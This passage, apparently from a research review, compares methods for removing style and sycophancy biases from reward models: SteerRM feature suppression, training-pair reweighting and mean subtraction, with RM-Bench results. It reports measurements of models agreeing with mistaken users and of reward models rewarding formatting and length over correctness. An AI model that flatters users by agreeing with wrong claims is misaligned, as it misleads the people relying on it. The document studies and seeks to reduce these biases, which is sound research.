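Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with mistaken users fell by about 20 points, and its agreement with correct users fell by about 40. AllenAI's model kept nearly all its agreement with mistaken users and lost most of its agreement with correct ones. On school maths, its agreement with mistaken users even rose, from 76 to 89 per cent of cases.

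Some loss of good agreement was unavoidable, because the model had got these questions wrong on its own. To keep the good agreement and lose the bad, a model would have to rely on the user only where its own judgment is weak. Fein and colleagues tested whether the models' activity distinguishes the two cases by training a simple classifier to tell good agreement from bad. They measured how often it would score a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.50. The classifier reached between 0.49 and 0.77, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for verbose and concise solutions.

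This fits one of the two explanations of sycophancy left open earlier, that the user's claim changes the model's estimate of which answer is correct. A model whose estimate has shifted to match the claim would be in much the same state whether the user was right or wrong. If the model instead added a fixed bonus for agreement, that bonus should have been easier to remove without making anything else worse. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because the model could encode whether the user is right in a way that a simple classifier misses. The failure to remove sycophancy is not evidence that these models lack a core, since they may be estimating correctness throughout but giving the user's claim too much weight.

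### Suppressing formatting features

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) work with smaller units than a whole direction. They had a language model write 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown formatting and one without. They ran both through a reward model and used a sparse autoencoder to break its activity into features. They looked for features that were more active on the formatted version, and by a similar amount in every pair. They chose the ten that best fit this pattern, set them to zero whenever the model scored an answer, and rebuilt the rest of the activity from the remaining features. The candidate features were mostly in the first few layers and responded to things like the asterisks that mark bold type.

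After debiasing, the accuracy of AllenAI's Tulu reward model fell by 5.5 points on RM-Bench's Easy split and 0.2 on Normal, but rose by 10.3 on Hard. This was the largest gain on Hard among six reward models, whose accuracy changed on average by −5.1, −1.0 and +7.3 points on the three splits. Even so, the Tulu model was still 86 per cent accurate on Easy and only 44 per cent on Hard. The debiasing method targeted Markdown, while RM-Bench also varies length.

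Sun and colleagues compared this with a cruder method. They averaged the difference in activity between formatted and plain answers, then subtracted that average from the activity for every answer at each layer they edited. In one Skywork model, accuracy on Hard rose from 47.3 to 81.5 per cent, but it fell from 88.9 to 20.8 on Easy and from 74.9 to 54.0 on Normal. The model now favoured plain answers and had lost most of its ability to judge content. Sun and colleagues blame the overlap between formatting and quality in the model's activity. Another possible cause is that the method subtracts the average even from plain answers, which may produce activity unlike any that occurred in training.

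The selected features can also help a reward model judge quality. When the researchers suppressed in the Tulu model the ten features they had found in the Skywork model, Tulu's accuracy on Normal fell from 73.8 to 63.4 per cent. The Tulu model evidently used some of these features for more than rewarding layout.

### Reweighting the training pairs

Wang, Donoway and Murfet change the training data instead. They began with a reward model built on Gemma 2, a Google language model with nine billion parameters, and 74,508 preference pairs from the Skywork collection. To find out which pairs had taught it to favour style, they made many small random changes to its parameters, staying close to the trained model and to a good fit with the data. Some of the resulting versions did better on a given training pair, and some did better on the Hard split. If the same versions tend to do both, giving that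 pair more weight in training should help on Hard. The researchers measure this by a covariance across the versions:

influence = −cov(loss on the split, loss on the pair − average training loss).

A negative influence means that more weight on the pair should lower the loss on the split.

They then set a target of a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard, in the proportions 2, −1 and −2. Every pair starts with a weight of 1, and a matrix calculation gives the smallest change in these weights that should produce the target. Pairs gain or lose weight according to how well their influence matches it. About 5 per cent of the pairs ended up with negative weights, so the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs. They then trained a new reward model on the reweighted data.

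| Method and reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, Gemma | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 |
| Reweighting with targets for each subject, Gemma | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 |
| Reweighting by length alone, Gemma (one run) | −41.3 | −3.3 | +30.0 |
| SteerRM, Tulu | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 |
| Subtracting the average formatting difference, Skywork | −68.1 | −20.9 | +34.2 |

Reweighting made style count for much less. The model lost about as much on Easy, where style had helped it, as it gained on Hard, where style had misled it. Accuracy on Normal fell slightly, so the model did not become better at judging content. This result is more informative than the same result from a method that only adjusts scores, because retraining could have improved the model's judgment and the target included a lower loss on Normal.

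Better data can improve how a reward model scores quality, which debiasing did not. Wang, Donoway and Murfet reproduce published results for two Skywork reward models built on the same Llama model with eight billion parameters. The older one was right in 74 per cent of Normal pairs and 49 per cent of Hard ones. The newer one, for which the developers had selected 26 million preference pairs, was right in 95 and 87 per cent. In the formula r = c q + w f, the reweighting mainly reduced w, while the new data also raised c or gave the model a better estimate of q. But a model with a high score on RM-Bench can still have other biases, since the newer model is the Skywork-Llama that almost never scored a hedged wrong answer in maths above a direct one.

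In one case, however, accuracy on Normal rose by 4.5 points in chat, even though the target there was no change. This happened when the researchers set separate targets for chat, code, maths and two kinds of safety prompt. Retraining may have led the model to rely more on content. But the researchers had computed the weights from the model's losses on the same chat prompts, and there are only 129 of them. On RewardBench 2, which was not used to compute the weights, accuracy fell by 4.3 points.

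### Chat, code and a reversed bias

The averages hide large differences between subjects. These are the Gemma model's accuracies before and after the simpler reweighting.

| Subject | Easy: before, after | Normal: before, after | Hard: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5%, 65.5% | 73.2%, 74.3% | 29.9%, 65.9% |
| Maths | 88.7%, 77.3% | 60.6%, 58.4% | 21.4%, 35.2% |
| Code | 73.0%, 73.2% | 52.2%, 52.9% | 29.1%, 29.4% |

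The Chat results are the best evidence that a core was already there. The model chose the right answer in three out of ten Hard pairs before the bias was removed and in two thirds of them afterwards, although the researchers had added no new pairs. RM-Bench makes the worse chat answer by putting factual errors into a good one. In the Normal split, the two answers therefore have the same style and much the same tone and confidence, so a model has little besides the facts to tell them apart. The model was right in 73 per cent of these pairs before the change. Something close to factual correctness was therefore already affecting the score, but style outweighed it in most Hard pairs. The inserted errors may have left some awkward sentences that gave them away, but these probably do not account for the whole result.

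Style probably still sways the model's individual comparisons in chat, but about equally often in each direction, which would explain the near-equal figures for Easy and Hard, 65.5 and 65.9. If the model now ignored style, and the rewritten versions were as good as the originals, both figures should be close to the 74.3 per cent on Normal. The balance also depends on the strength of the reweighting, which the researchers chose after trying several on this benchmark. The same strength only partly corrected the bias in maths.

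In code, accuracy on the Easy and Hard pairs stayed about 44 points apart, and the gap was only slightly smaller when the researchers gave code the largest of the separate targets. The model was right in 52 per cent of the Normal pairs, hardly better than guessing, so the cluster account seems to describe it well here. Even so, one would expect less weight on style to narrow the gap. Perhaps a model that can't judge code can only use style to fit people's choices, whichever pairs receive more weight. Whatever the reason, the weight on style differs between subjects, since it nearly vanished in chat but remained in code.

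To check whether word counts alone could achieve the same result, Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted the pairs by the difference in length between the two answers, giving less weight to pairs whose chosen answer was longer and more weight to the others. They did not reweight pairs with extreme differences, and they matched the overall scale to their own method. This reweighting was very crude, because the formula gives a negative weight whenever the chosen answer's length minus the other answer's length is more than about 0.4 standard deviations above average.

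The model's preference for long answers turned into a preference for short ones. Accuracy dropped to 46 per cent on Easy and rose to 72 per cent on Hard, so the model now did better when the worse answer had the richer style. On RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 9.4 points, compared with 1.5 for the more careful reweighting in the same run. But on Normal, where both answers have the same style, it fell by only 3.3 points, from 70.0 to 66.7 per cent. Such a small drop would be surprising if style and quality were inseparable in the model. However, this intervention was tried only once, and a milder version might have worked better.

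### When the longer answer was right

The careful reweighting had one serious side effect, a loss of accuracy on requests that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. In RM-Bench, the better answer to these requests is the one that helps. On the Easy split, where the helpful answer also has the richer style, accuracy on them fell by 44.1 points, from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent. On Normal it fell by 16.8 points, which accounts for nearly all of the decline in the overall Normal figure.

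Because every training pair has its own weight, Wang, Donoway and Murfet could look for the cause. They suspected pairs in which people had preferred a long, helpful answer to a short refusal. In 2,112 pairs, only the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. More than a quarter of them had negative weights, so the new model was trained to prefer the refusal in those pairs. Other pairs with an equally large difference in length averaged 0.56, so length explained about 60 per cent of the reduction and the rest was specific to refusals.

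The researchers then reset the weights of these 2,112 pairs to 1 and trained the model again. Accuracy on Easy now fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1, and accuracy on Normal fell by 4.5 instead of 16.8. Over the whole benchmark, accuracy on Hard still rose by 14.6 points, so correcting the bias had not depended on reweighting these pairs.

In these pairs, the longer answer was better because it answered the question. A method that aims to reduce the preference for style will treat them as examples of the bias unless its target distinguishes them. The separate targets made this distinction, and the fall on Easy was then only 1.7 points. Removing the influence of length is easy, but it is harder to know where length was good evidence of helpfulness.

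### A core, or features that nobody has removed?

In every recent model that Fein and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Wang, Donoway and Murfet tested, these methods changed how often the model ranked answers correctly. They would not have done so if style had no effect of its own on the score, as the core account holds. The pure core account is therefore wrong about length, formatting and confident wording in these models, but it could still be right about agreement.

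The cluster account is harder to rule out. Steady accuracy on the Normal split doesn't refute it, because a model could be choosing between those answers by surface features other than length and formatting. Fein and colleagues ran a stronger test by removing several features at once, including length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list of options. On RewardBench 2, Skywork-Llama's accuracy went from 89.4 to 88.9 per cent, Skywork-Qwen-8B's stayed at 85.4, and AllenAI's model lost about two points. If the cluster account is right, these models must use many other surface features, and the ones researchers have measured most must be among the least important for choosing correctly. The chat results make this harder to believe, because the models would also have to use surface features to detect factual errors in answers that otherwise look alike. The code results don't raise this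 difficulty, because the Gemma model could hardly tell good code answers from bad ones to begin with.
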